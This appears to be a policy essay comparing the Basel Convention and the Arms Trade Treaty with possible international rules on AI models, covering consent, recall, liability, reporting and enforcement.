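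B's workload would depend heavily on the form of consent. Suppose ten foreign developers each have 200 business customers in B and release four new versions a year. Under consent per shipment, B would have to approve 10 × 200 = 2,000 contracts at the start and 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 updates each year. Standing decisions would number at most 40 a year, even if every version counted as a new model. Consent on first supply would require ten decisions, then one for each update that broke B's conditions.

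Consent per shipment is therefore a poor fit for the bank's subscription. It could also make the service less safe, because if an update such as Fable 5's new classifier needed consent, B's residents would have to keep using the weaker version while their government considered the update. A general notification like Basel's would not help, because it covers only shipments with the same characteristics, and a provider may change a hosted model many times a year.

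Consent per shipment makes much more sense for the cloud company, because developers seldom hand over frontier weights, each transfer has a named recipient, and B cannot reliably undo a transfer. B could ask who will guard the weights and refuse if the answer is unsatisfactory. If the cloud company later wanted to send a copy to its customer in State C, B would become the supplier state and would have to notify C. The procedure should follow Basel's except for consent from transit states, because internet traffic can pass through countries that neither A nor B can predict.

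A standing decision would suit hosted access better. B could accept the model for the general public, refuse it for screening loans and require separate consent for any copy of the weights. The decision would apply whoever supplied the model, so if C had refused it, the cloud company in B could not serve it to the customer in C, even though the developer in A had never heard of that customer. The bank would also know before signing a contract whether it could use the model.

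Rotterdam's timetable would be far too slow, though. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June and had a version 5.1 by September. A government that took the full nine months Rotterdam allows would not have answered about the April model until January 2027, after at least two successors had appeared. A deadline of thirty to sixty days seems more realistic, and B would need to rely mostly on tests by others.

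Requiring consent only for the first supply would reduce the work further, but B's decision would soon be out of date. A modified seed usually remains much the same organism after approval, while a provider can give a model new tools or let it act without supervision. First-supply consent could work if the developer had to report each important change and B could reopen its decision. B would then depend on the developer to judge which changes were important, and the developer has a commercial reason to classify few of them that way.

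No version of consent works well for an open-weight release. Publishing the weights makes the model available in every country at once, so either one state's refusal blocks the release for the whole world, or the developer publishes anyway and the refusal has little effect. A would probably not give every other government a veto over its developers. Advance notice is more practical. If A had to send its test results to other governments thirty days before publication, B's banks and hospitals could at least fix the weaknesses the model was good at finding.

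### Silence from an overstretched ministry

When an importing state is slow to answer a notice about a waste shipment, the delay mainly hurts the exporter. With a hosted AI service, much of the harm would fall on the importing state's own residents. The countries with the smallest ministries would get new models last, and a developer might not bother to notify states with small markets at all.

The default should probably depend on whether B can reverse the decision. If B does not answer within sixty days, the developer could start offering hosted access, which B could still stop later. Silence should never count as consent to a transfer of weights, because B could not recover every copy if it later refused.

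A longer deadline will not help a government that cannot judge the evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the staff to run and adapt AI systems would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which is more than many states could justify. Countries could share a testing body or adopt a neighbour's decision. The EU's AI Act already requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission, rather than 27 governments, within two weeks of reaching a set level of training compute. That notice does not require consent, but a system of standing decisions could use the same channel.

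Poorer states could also make the developer pay for an assessment, as the Cartagena Protocol allows. A country with a large market could probably insist on this. India, for example, is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. A small country would have a better chance of getting developers to pay if the treaty imposed the same charge everywhere.

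### Censorship, protection and trade rules

China's rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" as well as to protect privacy and prevent discrimination. If a treaty obliged State A to enforce every refusal by State B, a democratic State A might have to punish its own developer for giving people in State B accurate answers about their government. State B can already block websites on its own, but such a treaty would require State A to help it restrict access.

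The treaty could limit A's duty to refusals based on listed grounds, such as dangerous capabilities, privacy violations or demonstrated discrimination. B would have to state its ground and evidence. B could still block other services under its own law, without A's help and subject to any human rights obligations it had accepted. B's officials could disguise a political refusal as a privacy case, but other governments would at least have a written reason to challenge.

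Refusal could also protect local companies. The June cut-off strengthened support for national AI industries in Europe and India, and a ministry that has put public money into a domestic model has a reason to find fault with a foreign one. Rotterdam guards against protectionism by requiring a matching ban on domestic production, but this would do little for AI if a state refused a single model such as Fable 5, which only Anthropic makes. For the safeguard to work, the refusal would have to cover a capability or a use. If B refused foreign models for loan screening because they discriminated, it would have to apply the same test to its own banks' models.

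Many states have also promised to open their markets to foreign services under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Whether and how these promises cover AI varies by country, and most of them predate the technology. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that American bans on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero on a service the United States had promised to admit. The GATS has exceptions, including for public morals, health, privacy and safety. The United States showed that its bans were necessary to protect public morals, but not that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

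B could face the same difficulty if it refused a foreign model and allowed a similar domestic one, or refused a Chinese model and allowed an American one with the same faults. Published criteria and a common test would make its refusals easier to defend. If a government requires a license for a service it has promised to admit, the GATS also requires it to tell the applicant its decision within a reasonable time. The Basel Convention allows an importing state to leave a notification about waste unanswered indefinitely, but B could breach its trade obligations if it did the same with a developer's notification.

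## Taking back a transfer, banning it and paying for the harm

Consent only determines whether a transfer may start. If State B later finds that it received something other than what it agreed to, somebody has to undo the transfer and pay for the damage. The Basel Convention has rules for returning waste and, since 2019, a ban on some exports. Its parties also wrote a protocol on compensation, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it.

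### Who must take waste back

Article 8 of the Basel Convention applies when every state involved has consented to a shipment but the companies cannot complete it as their contract requires, for example because the recycling plant has closed. The importing state informs the exporting state and the treaty's secretariat. If nobody can arrange another sound way to dispose of the waste within 90 days, the exporting state must ensure that the exporter takes it back, even if nobody did anything wrong.

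Article 9 of the Basel Convention assigns responsibility for illegal shipments according to fault. If the exporter or the producer of the waste was at fault, the exporting state has 30 days to have the waste returned, taking it back itself if necessary. If a return is impracticable, it must arrange sound disposal elsewhere. If the importer or the disposal company was at fault, the waste stays and the importing state has 30 days to ensure it is disposed of properly. If the states cannot tell who was at fault, they must cooperate to dispose of the waste "as soon as possible".

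Each government is therefore responsible for the companies under its jurisdiction. But Article 9 does not specify who decides which side was at fault, and a government can delay the return for years by denying that its company was at fault. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company shipped 103 containers to the Philippines as plastic for recycling, and customs officers found household rubbish in many of them. Canada at first said that it had no legal power to make the company take the containers back. It brought 69 of them home in 2019, after the Philippines recalled its ambassador. The Philippines had already disposed of the rest.

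### The Probo Koala

Neither article provides compensation for people injured by the waste. In Abidjan, the largest city in Ivory Coast, compensation had to come through courts and private settlements.

In July 2006 the Probo Koala, a ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura, arrived in Amsterdam carrying caustic residue from washing low-grade petrol. A port company started to unload the residue as ordinary ship's waste, but noticed the smell, tested the waste and raised its price from €27 to about €1,000 a cubic metre. Trafigura declined to pay that, and the port company pumped the waste back on board. In August a newly licensed contractor in Abidjan took about 500 cubic metres for roughly $35 a cubic metre and dumped it at open sites around the city. Yang (2020), in *Trade for the Environment*, puts the toll at 17 deaths and more than 30,000 injuries. Trafigura disputes that the waste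 could have caused deaths or serious injuries.

It was unclear whether the Basel Convention applied. The treaty excludes waste from a ship's normal operations if another treaty covers its discharge, and Trafigura had presented the residue as such waste. Nobody returned the waste to the Netherlands within 30 days. A French company later dug up contaminated soil and shipped it to France for treatment.

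Trafigura paid the Ivorian government about $200 million in February 2007 without admitting liability, and the government dropped its claims. In 2008 an Ivorian court sentenced the contractor's director to 20 years in prison. In 2009 Trafigura settled a case in London for £30 million, about £1,000 for each of some 30,000 claimants. Both sides said that independent experts had found no link between the waste and any deaths or serious injuries. Thousands of claimants never received their money, because a group that falsely claimed to represent them obtained part of the settlement. A Dutch court fined Trafigura €1 million in 2010 for illegally exporting the waste and concealing what it was. In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Ivory Coast itself had violated the victims' rights, and ordered it to set up a compensation fund.

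Trafigura bore most of the cost, the local contractor received the heaviest punishment, and a court was still ordering compensation 17 years later. The claimants in London could sue only because a law firm was willing to take their case in a country whose courts had jurisdiction over the company.

### The protocol on liability

In December 1999, the parties to the Basel Convention adopted a protocol that would have given such victims a standard way to get compensation. Setiawan (2022), in *The Basel Convention as an Evolving Treaty Regime*, treats it as applying the principle that polluters should pay. Under the protocol, the exporter is liable for damage, whether or not it was careless, until the disposal company takes possession of the waste and becomes liable instead. Both must carry insurance. Anyone who causes damage through negligence or by breaking the treaty's rules is also liable.

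The protocol needs 20 ratifications to enter into force. More than two decades after its adoption, it had about a dozen, none from a major industrial country. Even if it had been in force, it might not have made the Abidjan case simple, because liability without fault would probably have passed to the small local contractor when it took the waste. The victims would then have had to prove that Trafigura was at fault.

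### Developing countries for and against a ban

Many developing countries wanted the trade stopped, not just better paid for, and doubted that consent would protect them. *The Basel Ban* (Puckett, 1997), a campaigner's history, describes an Italian waste trader who said on Swiss television, on the eve of the treaty's signing, that getting one official's signature was no problem compared with his other obstacles.

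At the first conference of the Basel Convention's parties, in 1992, India's chief delegate reminded industrialised countries that they had asked poorer states, for the global good, to stop cutting down forests. In return, he asked them to "keep your own waste". At the second conference, in 1994, the European Union proposed letting exports for recycling continue to developing countries that volunteered to be listed. Senegal's delegate called the proposal "a mixture of nonsense", according to Puckett and Fogel (1994) in *A Victory for Environment and Justice*, an account published by Greenpeace. El Salvador's delegate asked why a ban was so difficult if industrialised countries sent only 1% of their hazardous waste outside the OECD, as they said. The chair of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, warned that any loophole would widen and that waste would flood from countries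 that could cope with it to countries that could not.

There was also a practical argument for banning exports. By 1995 more than 100 countries had individually banned imports of hazardous waste. In *Toxic Waste Trade Ban Firms Up*, Raghavan (1995) explains that traders got round these bans by mislabelling the cargo, and that the exporting and importing companies might both have vanished by the time officials found out. The importing countries therefore needed exporting governments to police their own companies. This seems the best argument for the export ban, because it holds even if some recycling is safe.

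The parties agreed in 1994 to ban exports from OECD countries to all others, immediately for final disposal and from the end of 1997 for recycling. India had second thoughts when they turned this decision into a treaty amendment in 1995. "We are not against trade in recyclables," an Indian delegate told Down To Earth, in *Recycled rows* (1995). An Indian metals body said that about 40% of some metals used in India came from recyclable waste. Indian officials argued that without imported scrap their industries would have to buy more expensive new metal from rich countries, and that mining could do more environmental damage than recycling. They denied opposing the ban and said they only wanted to protect trade in harmless scrap. Puckett, however, lists India, Brazil and the Philippines among the governments that argued against the ban.

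The next dispute was about the amendment's Annex VII, which lists the members of the OECD and the EU, plus Liechtenstein. Listed countries may not export hazardous waste to unlisted ones. India Environment Portal's *The way of all waste* (1998) reports that Slovenia asked to join the list in 1998 because it had a large battery-recycling plant and too few old batteries. Chile, South Africa, Brazil, Malaysia and others wanted criteria by which a country could qualify. Arab and African states answered, "No study. No criteria. No additions." They feared that one admission would lead to another until the ban meant nothing. The conference froze the list until the amendment took effect.

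That took until 5 December 2019, partly because the parties disagreed for years about how many ratifications the treaty required. NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Global ban on exporting hazardous waste to developing countries becomes law* reports 98 ratifications by then. The ban binds only states that have ratified it. Setiawan points out that it replaces a judgement about each shipment with a rule about groups of countries. An official in a listed state now refuses the export if the destination is not on the list, even if the importing government wants the waste.

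### Whether the treaty changed the trade

*Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013) is the best-known test of the Basel Convention's effect. It uses United Nations trade records for 124 countries from 1988 to 2008 and adds up the tonnage in 60 customs categories of waste, scrap, slag, residue and ash. It then compares trade between pairs of countries before and after one or both ratified the treaty or the ban.

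A simple comparison is misleading because countries chose when to join. Those that joined in 1992 exported an average of 1.5 million tons a year over the whole period, while those that joined in 2000 exported 390,000. Average exports per member would therefore have fallen as membership grew, even if no country had changed its behaviour. Kellenberg and Levinson dealt with this by estimating, in simplified form:

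ln(waste from i to j in year t) = a(i,t) + b(j,t) + c(i,j) + β × ban(i,j,t)

The term a(i,t) accounts for everything particular to the exporter in that year, such as its economic growth, and b(j,t) does the same for the importer. The term c(i,j) accounts for whatever is constant about the pair, such as distance. The last term shows whether trade from a richer to a poorer country changed more after ratification of the ban than these factors explain.

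Without these controls, the ban appeared to cut waste exports from richer to poorer countries by 33%. With all of them, the estimated reduction fell to about 15% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Waste also did not appear to be reaching poorer countries through rich ones that had not ratified. However, in a narrower set of 20 waste categories that are almost entirely hazardous, poorer countries that ratified the ban imported 44% less from richer ones. Ratification by the richer exporters, which the ban was meant to restrain, had no detectable effect.

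This is good evidence against a large effect, but it has gaps. The customs categories are so broad that a crushed car falls into the same one with or without oil in it. The ban was not yet international law, so the results reflect early ratifications and national rules. Kellenberg and Levinson also left out pairs of countries in years when they traded no waste, so a flow that a ban had stopped completely would have disappeared from their data instead of counting as a success.

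In *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, Deltas and Thakur (2023) used a method that keeps observations of zero trade. Their preliminary results suggest that the Basel Convention redirected trade, since members may not normally trade hazardous waste with non-members. When membership stood at 90%, joining cut the value of a country's waste trade with non-members by about half and nearly tripled its trade with members. Kellenberg and Levinson had similarly found that trade in the 20 hazardous categories was 48% higher once both countries had joined.

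Yang found from governments' reports to the treaty's secretariat that about 87% of the reported trade was between industrialised countries, whose imports quadrupled between 1998 and 2011. He argues that much of this trade is useful because it takes waste to specialised plants. His figures cannot measure smuggling, though, and most of the poorest countries lack the capacity to inspect what crosses their borders.

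Campaigners give the ban more credit. Puckett writes that known shipments to poorer countries dropped considerably after 1994. But Greenpeace's own count of proposed and actual deals had already fallen from 285 in 1992 to 146 in 1993, before the parties agreed on the ban. None of these studies measures whether workers and neighbours became safer, and a treaty could make them safer without reducing the tonnage shipped.

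### Recalling an AI model

A supplier can end hosted access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but the bank in State B would keep the answers it had received, and the developer in State A might still hold the bank's records. A take-back rule for hosted AI would therefore have to make the developer return or delete the customer's data. The rule could also copy the preference for alternative arrangements in Article 8 of the Basel Convention. A developer that withdrew a faulty model would then offer the bank an older one during repairs.

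With a licensed copy, the developer depends on the cloud company in B to delete the weights. The developer can reduce that dependence before delivery by allowing the model to run only on hardware that needs a new decryption key every month. If the developer stops sending keys, the copy stops working, unless the cloud company has extracted the weights. A recall order should also cover versions that the cloud company has retrained, because they keep most of the original's abilities.

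Nobody can recall published weights. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already sharing the files directly with one another. Taking Kimi K3 off the main download sites would make it harder to find but would not disable existing copies. Article 9 is useful here because it requires the exporting state to deal with the hazard some other way when return is impracticable. For AI, that could mean making the developer pay to find and fix the software flaws that its model can exploit.

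### Dividing fault between A and B

Article 9 would work reasonably well when one company in the example has plainly broken the rules.

| What went wrong | Who was at fault | What a rule like Article 9 would require |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a test showing that its model could break into company networks | The developer | State A makes it withdraw or repair the model and pay for deleting copies in B |
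| The cloud company ignored agreed security measures and a thief copied the weights | The cloud company | State B makes it close the leak, delete its copy if necessary and help trace the stolen one |
| The cloud company sent the weights to its customer in State C without notifying C | The cloud company, now as exporter | State B seeks deletion of the copy, with C's help |
| A stranger got past sound safeguards and used the bank's account to attack a hospital in State D | Neither side, or nobody can tell | States A and B cooperate, with no deadline |

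The attack on the hospital is the hardest case and the one governments fear most. State D has no part in the transaction, so Article 9 would give it no claim on A or B. Article 13 of the Basel Convention would help a little, because it requires governments that learn of an accident to inform other states at risk immediately. An AI agreement should have the same rule for attacks and stolen weights. Thirty days would be far too long for a response. Closing an account within a few hours is realistic, as is checking a data centre within a few days.

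Deciding who was at fault would require records. The developer has the logs of the bank's requests, and the cloud company has the logs for its own copy. Either may not want to share them. An agreement could require both to keep their logs and test results for a fixed period, and name a panel to decide fault when A and B blame each other.

Under the liability protocol's simpler rule for compensation, whoever controls the model pays. The developer would be liable for harm from the hosted model, and the cloud company for harm from its copy once it had taken delivery. But the protocol excuses a company from strict liability if it had appropriate security measures and the damage was wholly due to a third party's intentional wrongdoing. Almost every cyberattack is intentional, so the hospital would usually get nothing from a developer with appropriate security.

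Removing this exception would make developers pay for crimes they had tried to prevent, and some might respond by withdrawing from small markets. A compromise would be compulsory insurance that pays victims up to a fixed amount regardless of fault. It would suit open-weight releases less well because no customer takes delivery in the protocol's sense, so the developer would either stay liable indefinitely for a model that strangers had altered or never be liable at all.

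### A ban sorted by country

A ban like Basel's would bar listed supplier states from sending certain AI models or services to unlisted countries. The abandoned American rule of 2025 came close to such a ban for model weights, but it was meant to protect the United States, whereas developing countries had demanded the Basel ban to protect themselves.

For most AI, a ban of this kind would do more to exclude recipients than to protect them. India's argument about scrap metal is stronger for AI, because a country cut off from foreign AI might have no equivalent at any price. The ban would also block the service even where the recipient's government wanted it, and it would not cover trade between unlisted countries. If China were not on the list, as it is not on Basel's, its developers could supply the customers that the listed states had refused.

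Weak enforcement is still some reason for State A to police its own developers. A small ministry may be unable to stop a foreign company from selling a harmful service to its residents, just as customs officers could not spot every mislabelled drum. But A can police its developers without sorting countries by wealth. It could, for example, allow transfers of weights only to data centres that meet a security standard. A would then approve a well-guarded centre in Malaysia but refuse a poorly guarded one in Germany. Chile and Brazil wanted criteria of this kind in 1998. The Arab and African objection that exceptions multiply would be easier to answer if independent inspectors applied the standard to each data centre.

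African states wrote another rule that may suit AI better. Their 1991 Bamako Convention bans imports of waste into Africa and, according to Puckett, imports of products that are banned in the country that makes them. The EU's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring within the EU but does not stop European companies from selling systems for these practices elsewhere. Under a rule like Bamako's, a recipient state could refuse any AI service that the supplier state considers too harmful for its own residents. If supplier states accepted a matching duty not to export such services, the poorest recipients would not have to detect them.

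## Which states join, who reports and who enforces

A supplier state's duties protect people abroad only if that state has accepted them and carries them out. China and the United States are the main suppliers of frontier AI. China belongs to both the Arms Trade Treaty and the Basel Convention, but the United States belongs to neither.

### Membership and the largest suppliers

The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, including the United States, which told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Varisco, Maletta and Robin (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, noted that neither Russia, another leading exporter, nor the major importers India, Saudi Arabia and Egypt had signed. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted the treaty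 but joined in 2020.

Growth in the Arms Trade Treaty's membership has slowed. The treaty had 110 parties at the end of 2021 and has gained eight in the almost five years since. Several states that goods pass through on their way elsewhere have signed but not ratified it. They include the United Arab Emirates, which gave Swiss grenades to Jordan, and three countries that the US government considers diversion risks for AI chips: Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

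Almost every state has joined the Basel Convention. The United Nations' treaty register lists 191 parties, including the European Union. Of the 53 original signatories, only the United States and Haiti have not ratified. China ratified in December 1991, before the treaty took effect.

China's membership of both treaties is only mildly encouraging for an AI agreement. The Arms Trade Treaty lets China judge its own exports, and the Basel Convention gave it rights as a major importer of waste. Under an AI agreement, China would have to hold back companies that compete with American ones.

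The American record is more discouraging, because the United States stayed out of the Arms Trade Treaty even though its chief negotiator believed that joining would not require any change to American law. It might therefore stay out of an undemanding AI agreement too. Part of the difficulty is that the Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A president can make a less formal commitment alone, but the next president can drop it just as easily.

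If the same pattern held for AI, an agreement would bind Moonshot AI and DeepSeek but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. China would have little reason to accept that. An agreement that included the United States but not China would leave out Chinese developers, so a customer whom American developers refused could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The negotiators could provide that the agreement takes effect only when both countries have ratified it. The Basel Convention needed 20 ratifications and the Arms Trade Treaty 50, but these could come from any states. Naming particular states is risky because each of them can then block the agreement. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. It has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

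### Trade with states outside the treaty

Article 4 of the Basel Convention forbids parties to export hazardous waste to non-parties or import it from them. Article 11 makes an exception if the two states have a separate agreement that is no less environmentally sound than the treaty. The United States is not a party, but it has several such agreements, including one with Canada, that allow it to trade waste with parties.

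A state without such agreements loses most of its possible trading partners by staying out. In preliminary estimates by Deltas and Thakur, joining shifted a country's waste trade towards members, which suggests that the rule has some effect. The rule also gets stronger as membership grows, because each new party is one more country that outsiders cannot trade with.

The Arms Trade Treaty has no such rule. A party may sell weapons to a non-party after the same assessment it would make for any other buyer, and may buy from non-parties freely. Saudi Arabia therefore loses no supplier by staying out, and Russia keeps its customers without taking on the treaty's duty to assess exports. A state that joins gets a vote at the meetings, access to assistance and perhaps a better reputation, but must write reports and pay dues.

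Basel's rule against trade with non-parties looks attractive for AI because supply is concentrated. If the United States and China both joined an agreement with such a rule, very few states could realistically stay out.

The bar on trade with non-members would work against the agreement if only one of the two main suppliers, the United States and China, had joined. If that were China, State B, whose banks and hospitals use American models, would have to give them up to join, and would probably decline. An exception like Article 11 would let B join and make a separate deal with the United States. But the United States would then keep its customers without accepting the agreement's duties, as it has done with waste for more than thirty years. It would be safer to suspend the bar until both main suppliers had joined.

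### Annual reports on the arms trade

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must report their arms exports and imports by 31 May of the following year. They can report either authorised or actual transfers, and can leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, according to the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025).

*Status of Reporting*, a presentation by Nijs (2026) for the treaty's secretariat, gives two reporting rates for most years. One is the share of required reports that had arrived by the first annual conference after the deadline. The other also counts later reports.

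| Year of the transfers | Received by the first conference | Received by August 2026 | Share of reports kept from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

Late reports are still arriving, which partly explains why the figures for August 2026 seem to show a steady decline. Between March and August 2026, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles sent in 11 reports for years going back to 2017. The first-conference rates are a fairer comparison. They fell sharply in the first two years and have since stayed between 54% and 64%.

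When measured at the first conference after the deadline, the reporting rate for 2024 was the best since the 2015 reports, although the ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026), from the Control Arms campaign, describes it as the lowest yet. The Monitor also found that the share of parties whose reports were meaningfully transparent had reached its lowest level, which is probably the more serious problem.

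Much of the early fall came from a change in membership. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) gives a rate for 2024 of 68% for all parties and 83% for the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015. The rate for the newer parties follows from these figures:

68% of 113 reports due ≈ 77 received

83% of 61 reports due ≈ 51 received from the first group

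77 − 51 = 26 received from the other 52 states, or 50%

The first 61 states eventually filed 87% of their reports for 2015, so their performance has hardly changed. Many of the states that joined later have no established system for controlling arms transfers.

The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) sorts the obstacles to reporting into lack of awareness, lack of capacity, bureaucratic problems, and political or security concerns. It attributes many of them to a shortage of staff and money. Even a fairly well-organised government can struggle to report. Paraguay has digital systems that trace weapons from import to end user, but it told the working group that it had trouble combining data from different institutions and reconciling its administrative records with customs records.

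Governments keep 30% of their reports from the public. A shortage of staff cannot explain this, because a government that files a private report has already done the work of preparing it. Other parties to the treaty can still read these reports, but researchers, journalists and the country's own voters, who often notice suspicious sales, cannot.

For AI, much of the data would come from a few large companies that already record their customers. Instead of compiling its own figures, a small recipient state might be able to check the supplier state's and report only what it thought was wrong. This would reduce the work for the countries that now find reporting hardest.

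### What the August 2026 conference decided

At their conference in Geneva from 24 to 28 August 2026, the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty repeated their expectation that every state would submit its overdue reports and encouraged those in difficulty to ask for help. Their decisions attach no penalty to a missing report. The parties also supported an informal group to advise the secretariat on better reporting tools. Only 8% of reports come through the existing online tool.

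The conference encouraged regional meetings where officials could discuss actual cases of diversion. It called on all parties to regulate arms brokers. It also endorsed a step-by-step guide to assessing the risk of gender-based violence, under which officials should consider mitigating measures before deciding whether the remaining risk is overriding.

The parties put off the larger questions, including a five-year strategy for the treaty that Britain had proposed. The conference asked its next president, a British ambassador, to prepare a draft of the strategy for adoption in August 2027. Discussions on the list of weapons will also continue. Control Arms (2026) reports that only 53 parties, fewer than half, control exports of parts and components, although the treaty requires all of them to do so.

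The working group that prepared the conference had also heard about the war in Sudan. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian human rights organisation, called for stricter risk assessment of arms exports to the country. Delegations expressed concern but did not commit to any follow-up. Control Arms cited the war to argue that open-ended export licences are inconsistent with the treaty's clause on reassessment, but the working group made no specific recommendation on such licences.

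Varisco and colleagues had already noticed five years earlier that governments preferred to discuss formal and regulatory questions, while campaigners wanted to discuss difficult decisions about particular destinations. The governments' preference is understandable, since a government that criticises another's exports invites questions about its own. But as a result, the parties meet every year without judging whether any of them has broken the treaty.

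### Basel's compliance committee

The Basel Convention also requires annual reports, but it has a standing committee that promotes implementation and compliance and deals with states that fall behind. According to the convention's *National reporting*, the parties have asked the committee to classify every party's reporting performance for 2022 and 2023, publish the results as appropriate and recommend new targets. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat also counts reports, but no committee follows up with governments that fail to send them.

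The committee can also take up an individual country's case. The BRS Conventions secretariat, which serves the Basel Convention and two related treaties, describes a six-day meeting at which the committee worked with 13 parties having trouble with their reports or national laws. They included Burkina Faso, Chad, Gabon and Niger. The Cook Islands and Nauru had overcome their difficulties. In 2019 the parties welcomed the resolution of six earlier cases, including Guinea-Bissau's.

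These successes are modest and mostly concern paperwork. A state can have a suitable law and send in its reports while its customs officers let mislabelled containers through. The committee can recommend that the conference of the parties provide extra support or issue a cautionary statement, but it cannot fine a state or suspend its trade.

The parties have been looking for stronger measures for years, without much urgency. In 2020 and 2021 the committee was considering further measures against states that had failed to report for two or more years. Its current instructions concern states that have failed to report for five or more years.

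The committee's work on smuggling has a different weakness. The papers listed for its June 2026 meeting include a study of the extent of illegal traffic based on the parties' own reports (Basel Convention, 2026). Such a study will show the most illegal traffic in countries that look for it, and none in countries that neither inspect nor report.

Even so, an AI agreement would do better with a committee like Basel's than with none, as in the Arms Trade Treaty. A committee could explain duties to a small ministry that had misunderstood them, and a government is more likely to admit a failure to one that can offer help. The committee would be much less useful against a large supplier state that understood the rules and chose to break them.

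### Who discovers a breach

Both treaties leave enforcement to each party's own police, customs officers and courts, and neither has inspectors. Under Article 19 of the Basel Convention, a party that believes another has broken the treaty may inform the secretariat. If it does, it must also tell the accused state at the same time. But a government has to learn of the breach first, and it may not want to quarrel with a trading partner.

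Private organizations have uncovered many of the suspect shipments. Conflict Armament Research traced weapons, Basel Action Network tracked old computers, and a port company in Amsterdam tested the Probo Koala's waste.

These methods depend on a physical object that somebody can find. Copied model weights may carry no mark, and the answers from a hosted model can leave no trace outside two companies' computers. Campaigners could not follow either from State A's developer to the customer in State C as they followed a laptop.

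Outsiders could still check whether a provider had kept the safeguards it promised, because anyone with an account could test the model. Britain and the United States were able to test Kimi K3 without China's permission because Moonshot had put it on sale. But outsiders could not tell whether State A had carried out a proper export assessment unless it published the assessment.

Inspectors would therefore matter more for AI than for waste or rifles, at least in large data centres, where they could count chips and check customer records. An agreement could also protect employees who report a breach, since they may be the only people who know that a developer hid a test result or that someone copied a model's weights.

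### Help for states with little capacity

The Arms Trade Treaty's voluntary trust fund had paid for 119 national projects by August 2026, its tenth year, or about 12 a year worldwide. The European Union also pays for training materials and reporting templates. SIPRI, a research institute, helped Cameroon work out how to collect data on arms transfers, and the project produced a public manual in English and French that other countries can use.

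This help is hard to plan because donors decide what to give. The Small Arms Survey (2026), which assists governments with the treaty, told the conference that it needs to know the parties' priorities in advance to secure funding, ideally for several years at a time. The treaty's own finances are also weak. Some states have not paid their dues, and the conference warned that this puts future meetings at risk.

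The Basel Convention has 14 regional centres that train officials and help them write laws and reports. A regional centre can keep specialists whom a small country could not employ on its own. The compliance committee also tracks whether countries that received help later sent their reports, which is useful because a training course can be popular and still have no effect.

Independent testing is expensive, so an AI agreement would need far more money than either treaty provides, and donations are unlikely to cover the cost for a hundred countries. Testing centres modelled on Basel's regional centres would be cheaper, and a compulsory fee on developers would give them a steadier income than donations.

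### AI agreements with rules on transfers

Researchers have often looked to weapons control for models of AI agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) compares security agreements to draw lessons for AI. It covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities; the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons; the chemical weapons inspectorate; the Biological Weapons Convention; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting states coordinate their controls. The comparison does not include the Arms Trade Treaty or the Basel Convention.

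Two proposals contain rules on transfers that resemble parts of these treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.

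The coalition would also track advanced chips. Any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. That limit is roughly 47 times lower than the threshold in the American rule on remote access, measured by processing speed.

Article VI of the draft agreement covers transfers. It includes a rule on weighing the risk that a receiving party will divert what it gets, which is close to the exporter's duty in Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty. It also sets a presumption that transfers to states outside the agreement will be denied. This is milder than Basel's bar on trade with non-parties, because the presumption can be overcome in a particular case.

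Scher and colleagues would start their agreement with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. They would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and put pressure on those that refused, including through sanctions. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

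The United States and China would also be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that the rules are easier to change if fewer states have to agree, and that is an advantage in a field that changes this fast. The Basel parties took about a year and a half to bring their plastic waste changes into force after agreeing on them. But State B would have to follow rules that it could not amend, and its only suppliers would be the states that could amend them. In return, B could fairly ask for guaranteed access to ordinary AI services.

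The other proposal makes access to chips depend on a country's own laws. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would certify how well each state regulates frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without that certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, security features built into the chips.

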